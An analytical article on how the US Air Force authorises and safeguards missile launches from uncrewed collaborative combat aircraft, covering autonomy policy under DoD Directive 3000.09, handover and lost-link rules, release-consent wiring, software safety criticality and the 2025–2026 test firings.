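The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center said in its July 2026 announcement that A-GRA and AMS GRA allow rapid updates to mission software "without impacting airworthiness". In its 2025 slides, the U.S. Air Force said only that A-GRA "minimizes" the effect. The difference matters to whoever decides whether an aircraft may fly after an update.

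Some updates fit the stronger claim. If a supplier corrects how its software ranks two patrol routes that were both already routine, the new version sends the same kinds of request as the old one. The partitions, checks and monitor don't depend on which route ranks higher, so an airworthiness engineer should have nothing new to examine.

A new tactic can make a flight-control failure more likely even if the flight software is unchanged and every request stays within the approved limits. Suppose flight control has an undiscovered fault that causes a failure once in 10,000 violent roll reversals with missiles aboard. If the old mission software commanded one such reversal every 100 flight hours, the fault would cause a failure about once in a million hours. If the new tactic uses one every hour, the rate rises to about once in 10,000 hours.

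Harder manoeuvring also wears out the airframe. Engineers estimate a wing's safe life from how often they expect it to bear high loads. If new tactics double the number of 5 g turns, the wing reaches the end of that life sooner, and someone has to update the inspection schedule.

Other updates change the interface. A new message, a faster stream of requests or a program that needs more processor time can undermine the assumptions behind the partitions and checks. These updates need a new airworthiness assessment even if the supplier calls them mission software. A vendor can test its own product, but an update's effect on a particular aircraft depends on that aircraft's limits, weapons and flight software. Michael Bastin of Northrop Grumman therefore goes too far when he predicts in Inside Unmanned Systems that vendors will deliver AI updates "already validated for safety, enabling instant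 deployment".

The Air Force could make the stronger claim true for many updates by approving flight control against the worst behaviour the interface allows. Testers would replace the mission software with a program that sends extreme, contradictory and badly timed requests, and show that the aircraft stays safe. They would also record how often the approved mission software performs each demanding manoeuvre. When an update arrives, they could simulate it overnight and compare its requests with that record. An update that stays within the tested range could fly the next morning, and one that requests harder or more frequent turns would go to the airworthiness engineers first.

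## Who may authorise a shot and what the authorisation covers

A mission software update can change which shots the aircraft requests, but it should not change who may authorise them. In the intercept, the fighter pilot could authorise one missile at Track 7 because people higher in the chain of command had delegated that right, adding conditions as they did so.

### From the law to the operator

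The law of war sets limits on authorisation that no commander can waive. Attackers may aim only at military targets, must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect, and must take feasible steps to check what they are attacking.

Rules of engagement are often narrower than the law. The law might let a pilot attack an enemy fighter on either side of a boundary, while the rules forbid attacks east of it because the government does not want the war to spread. The rules can also set a standard for identifying targets. A shot beyond visual range might require two independent signs that the aircraft is hostile, such as a type of radar the enemy uses and a flight path that began at an enemy airfield.

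The commander then decides how much discretion to pass down. Air defence forces commonly use three settings. Under "weapons hold", crews fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under "weapons tight", they may fire at aircraft they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at any aircraft they have not identified as friendly.

These settings were written for people. A pilot under "weapons free" still considers each aircraft and can hold fire if something seems wrong. If a commander applied the same setting to a CCA, its software would assess each aircraft instead, and might fire on one just because it lacked a "friendly" label.

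### Four decisions in one shot

The phrase "a human decides" can refer to any of four decisions. A person or a machine has to name the target, judge that it is hostile and lawful to attack, permit the engagement, and choose the moment of launch. A pilot alone in a fighter may make all four decisions within seconds.

In the intercept, the operator picked out Track 7, judged the evidence against it and permitted the shot, and the onboard software chose when to fire within the 60 seconds allowed. Suppose mission autonomy had instead picked Track 7 from a dozen tracks, labelled it hostile and requested permission with 90 seconds left. The operator would still decide whether to permit the shot, but would have had little part in choosing the target and would have only the software's reasons to rely on. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which fuses sensor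 data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system.

When to launch is the easiest decision to delegate to software, since it depends mostly on range, speed and geometry. But delegating it also delegates some judgement, because the situation can change between the permission and the launch.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on these questions is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

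The directive does not define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for carrying this ambiguity over from the 2012 edition. The usual defence is that no single level suits every weapon, since a ship's gun with seconds to stop a missile cannot wait for the kind of approval a bombing raid should have. That is a good reason for flexibility, but without a definition two officials could read the phrase very differently and both claim to comply.

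Other provisions make the phrase more specific. The display must clearly show which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. Operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and training in what the system can and cannot do. None of these provisions requires a person to approve each shot.

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track, identify and prioritise targets, and time the shot. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The directive calls an autonomous system operator-supervised if an operator is watching and can stop it.

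When Stassis and other reporters call the CCA semi-autonomous, they mean how it flies. The same aircraft could still carry an autonomous weapon system as the directive defines the term.

The directive classifies a system by its intended use, so the table is based on the assumption that each instruction describes how the Air Force intends to use the aircraft.

| Operator's instruction | Class under the 2023 directive | Senior review needed? |
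|---|---|---|
| Fire at Track 7 | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Fire at the four aircraft in that formation | Semi-autonomous, because the formation is a specific group | No |
| Fire at any fighter of this type in this area for ten minutes | Autonomous, because a type of aircraft is not a specific group | Yes |
| Shoot down missiles aimed at this CCA, with an operator able to intervene | Operator-supervised autonomous | No, under an exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles |

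The distinction between the second and third rows can be hard to apply in combat. If the formation splits up and two other aircraft join one half, it is no longer obvious which aircraft the operator selected. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for tightening the definitions, including the one for target groups.

The exemption in the last row covers "materiel" targets. An incoming missile clearly qualifies, but it is harder to tell whether a crewed fighter does, because the directive relies on a separate military dictionary to define the term.

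The directive also classifies the missile. An AIM-120 switches on its own radar late in its flight and homes on what that radar finds. The directive treats such missiles as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that maximise the chance that only the selected target is in the radar's view when it switches on. If a friendly fighter is flying close to Track 7, the missile could home on it instead, even if the shot was properly authorised.

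### Senior review and its exemptions

Three of the department's most senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon system outside the exemptions before formal development and again before fielding. The Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Under Secretary for Policy are two of the three at both stages. The third is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding.

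For the first approval, reviewers check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that test plans include an enemy's likely countermeasures, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. By the second, the developers must have demonstrated these things and shown that they can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

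Purely semi-autonomous systems and some non-lethal weapons are exempt from the review. Operator-supervised weapons are also exempt, within set conditions, when they defend bases, crewed platforms or deployed uncrewed vehicles against materiel targets. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

A semi-autonomous CCA is exempt from review only if it has no mode in which it is meant to work autonomously, so even an unused setting for "any fighter in this area" would require a review. Commanders in the field may not use or modify a system to go beyond the exemptions without approval, so a general could not add that setting during a war on his own authority. An autonomous system that has already passed review needs a new one if its algorithms or intended targets change substantially, which would be difficult to combine with overnight software updates.

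The directive also requires the department to have programmes document any decision that a system is exempt. If the Air Force treats the CCA as semi-autonomous, such a document should exist, and it would be more informative than any of the press releases about the missile tests.

### Does US policy forbid autonomous release?

The 2012 US directive on autonomous weapons neither banned them nor required a "human in the loop", a phrase it never used, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. Press reports have often claimed that US policy does one or the other. The directive's 2023 edition did not add a ban. Michael Horowitz, who was in charge of the policy at the Pentagon, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

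*YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) quotes the Air Force's assurance that CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons". This is a commitment about one programme and goes further than the directive, so the Air Force could drop it without breaking the directive if a CCA passed the senior review.

The policy may also be changing. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. In late July, Tan still described the update as a future event. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline, so the 2023 text is a reliable guide to US policy only up to the summer of 2026.

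The memorandum calls for an update that respects the chain of command, but its general aim is to speed up the use of AI. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the Defense Secretary to ask how the department would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or curtailed commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Senate's draft defence bill would put some of the directive's testing rules into law and require "appropriate levels of human judgment" in planning attacks. The draft does not define the phrase either.

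NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, carrying a Bloomberg report, describes a revision of the joint targeting manual that the Pentagon approved in April without announcing it. The manual describes an expected change from people starting actions to AI starting them while people monitor, and it raises the possibility of completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The reply and the manual can both be accurate, since the reply is about present practice and the manual is about a possible future. But because doctrine now includes this expected change, present practice is weak evidence of what a CCA will be allowed to do in 2032.

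### Who permitted the missile firings

The best documented shot comes from an Australian test that Boeing (2025) announced on 9 December 2025. An MQ-28, an F/A-18F fighter and an E-7A airborne radar and command aircraft took off from separate places. An operator aboard the E-7A took charge of the MQ-28 in the air. The F/A-18F identified and tracked a fighter-sized target drone, and all three aircraft shared the data. The MQ-28 then adjusted its position, received authorisation from the E-7A and destroyed the drone with an AIM-120.

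The two American shots are harder to divide up in this way.

| | MQ-28, December 2025 | YFQ-44A, July 2026 | YFQ-42A, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Flying target drone | Digital target | Digital target |
| Who identified it | F/A-18F | Not established | Not established |
| Who permitted the shot | Operator aboard the E-7A | A human operator under Air Force policy; which one is not established | A human operator under Air Force policy; which one is not established |
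| Who chose the moment of launch | Not clear from Boeing's account | Not established | Not established |

Stassis reports that Anduril described the YFQ-44A's shot as beyond line of sight, so the order may have reached the aircraft through a relay. That would make it a more demanding test of remote authorisation than a shot ordered from a nearby fighter, but Stassis does not say where the operator was.

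Turkey's Kızılelma shot down a jet-powered target drone in November 2025, shortly before the MQ-28's success. Baykar publicised the aircraft's radar and the Turkish missile it fired. It is also not established who permitted that shot, or from where.

Even the MQ-28 test reveals little about the hardest decision, which is judging whether an unknown aircraft is hostile, because everyone involved presumably knew beforehand that the drone was the target. The test did show that identification and authorisation can be split between aircraft, since the fighter with the best view identified the target and an operator in the E-7A gave permission to fire. An operator in that position depends on the shared data being right, because the E-7A's crew could not check the target by eye.

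### What "pilot-defined" leaves open

It is hard to compare the Air Force's assurance that a human operator decides on weapon release with General White's statement that CCAs can fire autonomously within parameters a pilot has defined.

They agree on a narrow reading, in which the pilot selects Track 7 and permits one missile, and the software picks the best moment to fire in the next minute. The parameters then limit a single shot, and the system is semi-autonomous under the directive.

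On a wide reading, the pilot draws a box on the tablet, selects a type of enemy fighter and allows attacks for ten minutes. White's description still fits, because a pilot defined the parameters. An official could also say that a human decided, because someone chose to activate the box. But the software would now select the targets, and the system would count as autonomous under the directive.

The Air Force's assurance does not specify how many shots one human decision may cover, nor does White's phrase specify how wide the parameters may be. A single published rule would settle most of this, for example one requiring an operator to select each target individually before the aircraft may fire at it.

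### Limits of time, area and target

An authorisation relies on what the operator knows when giving it, and that information goes out of date. An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second covers 15 kilometres in one minute and 150 kilometres in ten. An operator who permits fire at hostile fighters in a box of airspace for 60 seconds therefore needs to know what is in the box and within 15 kilometres of it. If the permission lasts ten minutes, an airliner 140 kilometres away could enter the box before it ends.

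Limits also have to allow for the missile's flight time. Suppose a missile needs 40 seconds to reach Track 7, which is 6 kilometres west of the boundary line at launch. If Track 7 turns back towards the line at once, it crosses after 24 seconds and is 4 kilometres east of the line when the missile hits it, even though the aircraft obeyed its order to fire only while Track 7 was west of the line. To be sure of a hit west of the line, the aircraft would have had to wait until Track 7 was at least 10 kilometres west of it. Similarly, a missile launched in the last second of a 60-second permission arrives about 40 seconds after the permission has expired.

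The directive's limits apply to the whole engagement. Testing must give enough confidence that a system will complete engagements within the time and area its commander and operator intended. A system that cannot do so must end the engagement or ask the operator again. For a missile that nobody can recall, the only sure way to comply is to calculate before launch whether it can complete the engagement within those limits.

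Limiting an authorisation to one target is hard because the operator means a particular aircraft, while the equipment follows a track. When two aircraft pass close together, tracking software can swap their labels, so that permission to fire at Track 7 applies to the wrong aircraft. Designers can make the permission lapse whenever the track merges with another or disappears for more than a few seconds. An enemy could exploit that rule by flying close to other aircraft, but the only consequence would be a new request to the operator.

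### Handing over control

The directive defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system, and it gives no procedure for handing a CCA from one operator to another.

A safe handover needs three messages. The outgoing operator offers control, the incoming operator accepts it, and the aircraft confirms to both who now has control. If the acceptance is lost, control should stay with the outgoing operator. Otherwise the aircraft could have no operator for a while, or two people could each believe they control it.

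Control of the aircraft and the authority to permit a shot can also belong to different people. A fighter pilot might direct the CCA's movements while a controller in an E-7A decides whether it may fire. This can suit a crowded battle, where the controller sees more of the other aircraft than the pilot does. But each must know which authority the other has, or the pilot may position the CCA for a shot that the controller does not intend to allow.

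A handover is harder to deal with when a permission is still in force. Suppose the first pilot authorises the shot at Track 7 and hands the CCA to a second pilot 20 seconds later, with 40 seconds of the permission left. The second pilot has just heard about the overdue friendly aircraft. If the permission carries over, the CCA may launch before the second pilot has looked at Track 7. If permissions lapse at every handover, the second pilot has to decide afresh, which takes a few seconds and may lose the shot. In most cases a lost shot is easier to accept than the loss of a friendly aircraft, because the enemy aircraft can be attacked again.

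### Withdrawal and a lost link

An operator who learns something new must be able to withdraw permission before launch, but even a fast withdrawal can arrive too late. If a withdrawal takes 3 seconds to reach the aircraft and take effect, and the launch is equally likely at any moment in the remaining 40 seconds, the missile will launch before the withdrawal takes effect in about 7.5 per cent of cases. An operator who may need to withdraw permission can reduce this risk by fixing the launch time instead of leaving it to the software.

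The CCA may not fire if the link fails before any permission arrives, but if the link fails just after, the aircraft has a valid permission that nobody can withdraw. The 2012 edition of the directive barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms that had lost communications from engaging any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 edition drops that sentence, although its definition of semi-autonomous has much the same effect. Neither edition prevents the aircraft from firing at Track 7 after the link fails, because the operator had already selected it.

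One argument for letting such a permission stand after the link is lost is that an enemy could otherwise stop any shot by jamming the radio. The argument against it is that jamming often comes when the situation is changing fastest, and the operator may have had a good reason to cancel.

Designers can compromise by having the operator's equipment renew the permission every second and letting the permission lapse after several missed messages in a row. Suppose 5 per cent of messages go missing at random. If the permission lapses after two consecutive misses, these losses would cancel about 13 per cent of valid permissions over a minute. If it lapses after five, they would cancel only about one in 60,000, and a jammed permission would still end within about five seconds. An enemy who can jam for five seconds can still prevent the shot, so this design puts the operator's ability to withdraw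 permission ahead of certainty of firing. That seems the right choice for early CCAs, which will usually have a crewed fighter nearby that can take the shot.

### A ban, human control or delegation

Britain's 2022 policy on AI in defence requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can be real-time supervision, but the policy also accepts control through operating limits that people set in advance. It could therefore allow something close to White's pilot-defined parameters, even though British ministers say they oppose fully autonomous weapons.

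Human Rights Watch has campaigned since 2012 for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons. It mainly objects that software cannot make the judgements the law of war demands, such as weighing civilian harm against military advantage, and that there may be nobody to hold responsible for the result. These objections are strongest for attacks on people on the ground. A fighter at 30,000 feet over the sea is much easier to classify than a person on the ground, although airliners also fly there.

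The International Committee of the Red Cross recommended in 2021 that states ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended strict limits on the type of target and on the duration, area and scale of use, along with human supervision and the ability to intervene. The Track 7 authorisation sets nearly the same limits. A CCA permitted to attack military aircraft in a small area for a minute might satisfy most of the Committee's limits, depending on whether states treat an attack on a crewed fighter as an attack on an object or on the person inside.

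The US position is that weapons authority may be delegated under certain conditions. Its supporters argue that an enemy may jam every communications link, that a person may be too slow to stop an incoming missile, and that a commander who chooses the area, time and targets has exercised judgement before the weapon acts. Supporters of a ban or of direct human control reply that a judgement about a class of future targets is not a judgement about the aircraft the missile will hit. How much that difference matters depends on how often the situation changes between the decision and the shot, so a 60-second permission is much easier to defend than a ten-minute one. Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international talks still have no agreed definition of autonomous weapons.

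Delegation also depends on officials applying the conditions strictly, and the public has little evidence that they do. Breaking Defense reports that as of 2019 no weapon had needed the senior review. DefenseScoop (2023) repeatedly asked the Pentagon whether any had gone through it since, but got no answer. Congress has begun to require reports on the approval of autonomous weapons, and the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* extends this to notification of waivers. Legislators may therefore learn when the department skips a review, but they will not learn from these notices how hard a review is to pass.

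## How an authorisation reaches the missile, and the safety evidence for that path

After the operator in the intercept authorises one missile at Track 7, the authorisation must cross a radio link and pass several checks, and several electrical circuits must close, before the missile can launch. A fault on this path could launch a missile without authorisation or prevent an authorised launch. The Air Force has published little about the CCAs' weapons wiring, but military standards describe how such a path should work.

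### From the tablet to the weapons computer

The aircraft must first check that the command came from its operator. The operator's equipment can calculate a short code from the message and a secret key, and send the code with the message. The aircraft holds the same key, repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. With a 64-bit code, someone guessing without the key would succeed about once in 18 quintillion attempts. An enemy could also record a genuine command and broadcast it again later, so each message needs a serial number that the aircraft accepts only once. These checks cannot show whether the operator made the right decision or whether an enemy has captured the operator's tablet.

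Next, the aircraft has to match the permission to a target. Its picture may differ slightly from the operator's display, so the message should give Track 7's position as well as its number. If that position is four seconds old and Track 7 flies at 250 metres a second, Track 7 could now be up to a kilometre away. If the aircraft's picture shows two aircraft within that kilometre, it cannot determine which one the operator meant and should query the operator again.

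The aircraft then checks that the permission is still valid, which depends on its clock as well as its position estimate. If the clock is five seconds slow, the aircraft will accept a 60-second permission for 65 seconds. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) recommends that designers consider a time of validity for every safety-significant command.

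The weapons computer then takes over. It tracks which weapon is mounted where and controls the release equipment. Before a launch, it confirms that the missile is working, the target is in range and the aircraft is flying steadily enough. On an aircraft with an internal bay, it also confirms that the doors are open.

The launch command has to reach the right missile. The US Military's *Aircraft/Store Electrical Interconnection System* (2025), known as MIL-STD-1760, defines the electrical connection between an aircraft and its weapons. Each missile takes its address from the wiring of the connector it plugs into, according to *MIL-STD-1760*, a tutorial by the chip maker Holt Integrated Circuits. A missile on station 1 therefore has address 1, whatever the software has recorded. An extra wire acts as a check, so a single broken connection makes the address invalid instead of changing it to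 another station's.

### Master arm and release consent

In a crewed fighter, master arm is a cockpit switch that the pilot turns on shortly before combat. While it is off, the firing circuits have no power, so pressing the trigger by accident launches nothing. Turning on master arm makes the weapons usable, and pressing the trigger orders a particular launch.

An uncrewed aircraft needs a power switch that the operator can control remotely. The Department of Defense's precepts recommend isolating power from the firing circuits until someone intends to fire, and energising weapons as late as possible. Suppose a fault elsewhere would send a false launch signal once every 10,000 hours that the power is on. If the power stays on for a four-hour mission, the chance of an accidental launch is 1 in 2,500. If it is on for only three minutes, the chance is 1 in 200,000. But if mission software can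 turn on the power by itself, master arm doesn't protect against a fault in that software.

Release consent is a safeguard in MIL-STD-1760 with its own wire between aircraft and weapon, separate from the data connection. The weapon must ignore safety-critical commands from the data connection unless this wire carries a voltage, nominally 28 volts. Because a launch needs both the voltage and a command, neither a corrupted message nor a short circuit that puts 28 volts on the wire can launch the missile alone.

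Release consent is a voltage supplied by a circuit on the aircraft, not a person's consent, despite its name. The designers decide what controls that circuit. If it supplies the voltage only after an operator's message arrives through hardware that mission software cannot reach, the voltage reflects a human decision. But if one program can both send the launch command and switch on the voltage, a single software fault can do both, even on an aircraft with the right connectors and voltages.

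Arming a mechanical interlock also removes one obstacle to release without starting the release. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-2088B*, a standard for bomb racks, requires that moving the safety interlock to "armed" neither open the latches nor supply power to release the weapon.

Protection against faulty software that issues false commands requires at least one condition that the software cannot meet by itself. Adding more checks to a single message would not provide this protection, because a correctly composed false command would pass them. A 16-bit check code misses about one random corruption in 65,536, and requiring two such messages reduces that to about one in 4.3 billion, but two false commands that the software composes correctly will both pass.

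### Five different hazards

Engineers need to separately analyse each way a shot can go wrong, because a safeguard against one may do nothing about another, or make it worse.

| Hazard | Example in the intercept | Main protection | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch without permission | The missile leaves while the aircraft is waiting for an answer | Isolated power, release consent, separate commands | Fault analysis; tests with invalid commands |
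| Launch at the wrong target | The aircraft matches the permission to the overdue friendly aircraft | Target matching; permission that lapses when tracks merge | Trials with real aircraft, including friendly ones |
| Failure to launch | A bay door sticks until the permission expires | Reliable equipment; a second missile | Repeated launches and ground tests |
| Failure to stop | The operator withdraws permission, but the missile launches anyway | A cancel command that bypasses mission software | Timed tests with late and lost messages |
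| Unsafe separation | The missile hits the aircraft as it leaves | Limits on speed and manoeuvre at launch | Wind tunnel tests, carriage flights and launches |

Safeguards against launching without permission make failure to launch more likely. If a valid shot has to pass eight checks and each independently blocks 1 per cent of valid shots, about 7.7 per cent of valid shots will be blocked. The Department of Defense's precepts guide lists inadvertent firing, firing on unintended targets and damage from the aircraft's own weapons among its example mishaps, but does not list failure to launch separately. A programme therefore has to set a separate limit on blocked valid shots, or its safety engineers will have little reason to stop adding checks.

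A failed launch can still be dangerous, because the aircraft may return carrying a missile that has received its launch command and is in an unknown state. The guide recommends treating an uncrewed system as unsafe until someone can verify that it is safe, and designing it so that crews can make leftover weapons safe when it returns.

A command withdrawing permission to fire needs its own route to the weapon. The guide recommends keeping the abort function separate from AI software, possibly with a separate command path. Cutting off release consent directly would work even if the mission software had frozen. In one of the guide's examples, an aircraft receives a fire command just before losing its link. When the link returns, the aircraft and its weapons should go to a state planned in advance, which should stop the old launch sequence from resuming by itself.

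Separation is partly a matter of geometry. If an ejector pushes a missile downwards, the gap between missile and aircraft after t seconds is roughly

d = ut + ½ngt²

where u is the ejection speed, n is the aircraft's load factor and g is the acceleration due to gravity. In level flight (n = 1), a missile ejected at 6 metres a second is about 2.2 metres clear after 0.3 seconds. If the aircraft is pushing its nose down hard enough for n to be −1, the gap is only 1.4 metres. A weak ejector that manages 2 metres a second would leave 16 centimetres. The formula ignores the air's force on the missile, which can push it back towards the aircraft, so engineers also have to measure real launches.

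### How much evidence the software needs

MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (2012), rates most hazards by severity and probability. A catastrophic hazard with a probability below one in a million still counts as a medium risk.

That method works poorly for software, because engineers rarely have a failure history for a particular program. According to a presentation from NDIA, an American defence industry association, analysts set the probability of a software failure to 1 when they have no evidence for a lower figure. If an accidental launch requires both a false software command and a false release-consent voltage, the hardware alone must then keep the probability of a launch below one in a million.

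MIL-STD-882E instead combines severity with the software's degree of control to give a criticality index from 1 to 5, where 1 requires the most work.

| Category | What the software can do | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Control hazardous equipment with no chance of safe intervention | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Control it, with time for independent safeguards to intervene | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
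| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issue commands that someone else must complete, or supply safety-critical information, with redundant safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | Supply less critical information for an operator's decisions | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Nothing that affects safety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, the programme must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. Index 2 leaves out the code analysis, and index 3 leaves out the design analysis as well. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires no safety-specific analysis or testing. "Semi-autonomous" here describes how much control a piece of software has, which differs from the meanings it has for flights and for weapons.

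An accidental launch could kill the crew of a nearby fighter, so its severity is catastrophic. If mission software can release a missile unaided, the software belongs in category 1 and needs the full set of analyses.

If a person must complete the launch by a separate action, the software can move to category 3 and index 2, provided there are also redundant, independent safeguards. A button on the operator's tablet is not enough if the same software could generate the button's message.

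Software that only advises the operator can still be safety-critical, because advice that Track 7 is hostile could lead to a friendly pilot's death. Such software does not belong in category 4, with index 3, because that category covers information the standard calls "safety-related", a term it reserves for hazards of marginal or negligible severity. If there are redundant safeguards, it belongs in category 3, the same as software that prepares a launch for a person to complete; otherwise, it could need the same work as software that fires by itself.

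A design in which software fires unless the operator objects is in category 2 only if the operator has time to intervene. If a withdrawal takes three seconds and the software can fire one second after choosing a target, the design is in category 1.

The category depends on what the design allows, regardless of orders. The Air Force's assurance that CCAs will not use weapons autonomously therefore cannot lower the index of software that can do so. Adding a mode that lets software choose any fighter in an area could raise the index even if the wiring stayed the same. Department of Defense guidance in the standard also puts design changes and engineered safeguards ahead of procedures and training, and advises against relying on them alone for the most severe hazards.

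Index 1 adds code analysis to the tasks required at index 2. This analysis is a poor fit for learned software, because a neural network's code may be short and easy to check while its behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers. Designers can avoid much of this problem by letting the network request a shot but giving it no control over release.

If the programme omits the work required for index 1 software, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The programme manager must then either pay for the work or ask a more senior official to accept the risk.

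The U.S. Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), a revision of the standard, added provisions on reducing civilian harm. NDIA slides from 2024 describe a working group that will recommend whether to revise the standard again or replace all or part of it with one from outside government.

### What the precepts for unmanned systems add

The 2021 precepts guide applies these ideas to uncrewed aircraft, vehicles and vessels. It recommends at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent a launch by itself. It also recommends that firing require at least two separate messages in the right order, each resulting from a separate action by whoever controls the aircraft. The guide is advisory, but programmes are expected to record and justify any departure from it.

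Its advice on the arm and fire commands is that "both messages should not originate within the UxS launching platform" (UxS means unmanned system). This could mean either that the aircraft may generate one of them, so that the operator arms the missile and software chooses when to fire, or that it may generate neither. The 60-second permission in the intercept fits only the first reading.

The guide also allows a "control entity" to be either a person or software. It prefers human control but accepts software's consent to a launch if an operator has set or checked the criteria beforehand. Two separate actions by one program would not protect against a fault in that program, so the recommendation works best if a person takes at least one of them.

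Elsewhere the guide advises more strictly that AI should not control the engage and fire functions or the systems that release or ignite weapons. General White's statement that CCAs can carry out the firing sequence autonomously is compatible with this advice if a simple, fixed program in the weapons computer runs the sequence. The statement and the advice would be much harder to reconcile if a learned program controlled it.

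### Weapons safety boards

Each military service has a weapons safety board to review the work of a programme's engineers, who may miss a hazard or be under pressure to keep to the schedule. The Department of Defense's *Preparation Guide for the Joint Services Weapon Safety Review Safety Data Package* (2014) names the Air Force's Nonnuclear Munitions Safety Board, the Navy's Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board and the Army Weapon System Safety Review Board. The programme gives reviewers a safety data package containing its hazard analyses and test results. The services' weapon safety specialists also discuss shared problems in a Department of Defense working group.

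Reviewers have decades of evidence about the AIM-120, which has been in service since 1991, but much less about an uncrewed aircraft that launches it on a radioed command. The Department of Defense's precepts state that a component proven safe in one system may not be safe in another, and that the interfaces need particular attention. For a CCA, the board therefore needs evidence about the whole route from the operator's action to the launcher.

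SAE International's *Considerations for Safe Store Operation on Manned and Unmanned Vehicles* also bases its advice on experience with weapons on crewed aircraft. That experience is useful for wiring and interlocks, but crewed aircraft have a pilot who can notice a problem and turn off master arm. A CCA's designers have to replace that safeguard, and a reviewer should ask which part of the aircraft now provides it.

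### The three stages of testing in 2026

The Air Force tested the YFQ-44A's weapons in stages, starting in February with inert missiles under the wings. On these flights, engineers check vibration, the clearance around the missile and the data connection as the aircraft flies gradually harder manoeuvres, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force Begins AIM-120 Beyond Visual Range Missile Integration*. These flights address handling and part of the separation hazard, such as a missile shaking loose, but they cannot show how the missile behaves after release.

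Testers then checked the data link between the aircraft and the weapon. The U.S. Air Force says they confirmed in simulation that the aircraft carried out operators' commands precisely. These checks address failure to launch. They address launch without permission and failure to stop only if testers included commands that the aircraft should refuse or cancel, and the Air Force's account does not mention any.

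Such tests would be quick to run. A ground rig could send one bad command a second, or 43,200 in 12 hours, each with an expired permission, a wrong key or messages in the wrong order. If the aircraft rejected them all, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate at which it wrongly accepts that mix of commands would be about 7 in 100,000.

The July launch tested the complete sequence in flight, including the missile's separation from under the wing. Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026) calls the missile a live munition, while an Air Force spokesperson told Stassis that it was inert. Both descriptions fit a missile with a working rocket motor but no explosive warhead.

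The YFQ-42A went through similar stages before its November launch, which took place at the Navy's China Lake range in California, according to Airforce Technology. The aircraft fired the missile from its internal bay, so the YFQ-44A's underwing launch was little help in predicting how it would separate.

One successful launch is very weak evidence of reliability, because it is consistent with a failure rate of up to 95 per cent. It also tests separation at only one combination of speed, altitude and load, so engineers use it mainly to check their models. An operator had authorised each shot, so neither launch tested whether the missile would stay on the aircraft without authorisation.

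### What a digital target leaves out

Anduril's Mark Shushnar told Breaking Defense that in the test, the company's Lattice software received a target track, an operator ordered the aircraft to attack the target, and the aircraft fired as instructed. The aircraft therefore did not have to find or identify the target.

General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force Chief of Staff, said that the missile "was tracking the target". Its radar had no real target to detect, so the missile was presumably following position data supplied to it. Such a test can check the messages between aircraft and missile, but not whether the missile's radar would lock onto Track 7 rather than a friendly fighter flying beside it.

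Digital targets can test how the system responds when a track's label changes. Testers could authorise a shot at a hostile track, relabel it as friendly before launch and see whether the aircraft cancels the shot. But the testers supply the correct label, so the test cannot show how often the system would mislabel a real aircraft. If the system labelled a friendly aircraft as hostile, an operator relying on that label could authorise a shot at it, and the shot could go ahead even if every later safeguard worked correctly.

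Australia's MQ-28 test went further because the F/A-18F had to track a real drone, though it too provided little evidence about identification. In a stronger test, testers would fly friendly, neutral and simulated enemy aircraft without telling the operators or software suppliers which was which, and would simulate the shots. They would need about 150 independent encounters with friendly aircraft, with none mislabelled, to show with 95 per cent confidence that the system mislabels fewer than 2 per cent of them.

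## How a fault in one layer can defeat another

A missile can hit a friendly aircraft even if every layer meets its own requirements. Suppose Track 7 in the intercept is the overdue friendly aircraft without a working radio, and the software has labelled it hostile. Flight control stays within its limits, and mission autonomy requests a shot that would be allowed if its picture of the situation were correct. The operator applies the rules of engagement to the evidence on the tablet, and the weapons circuits close only after a valid permission arrives.

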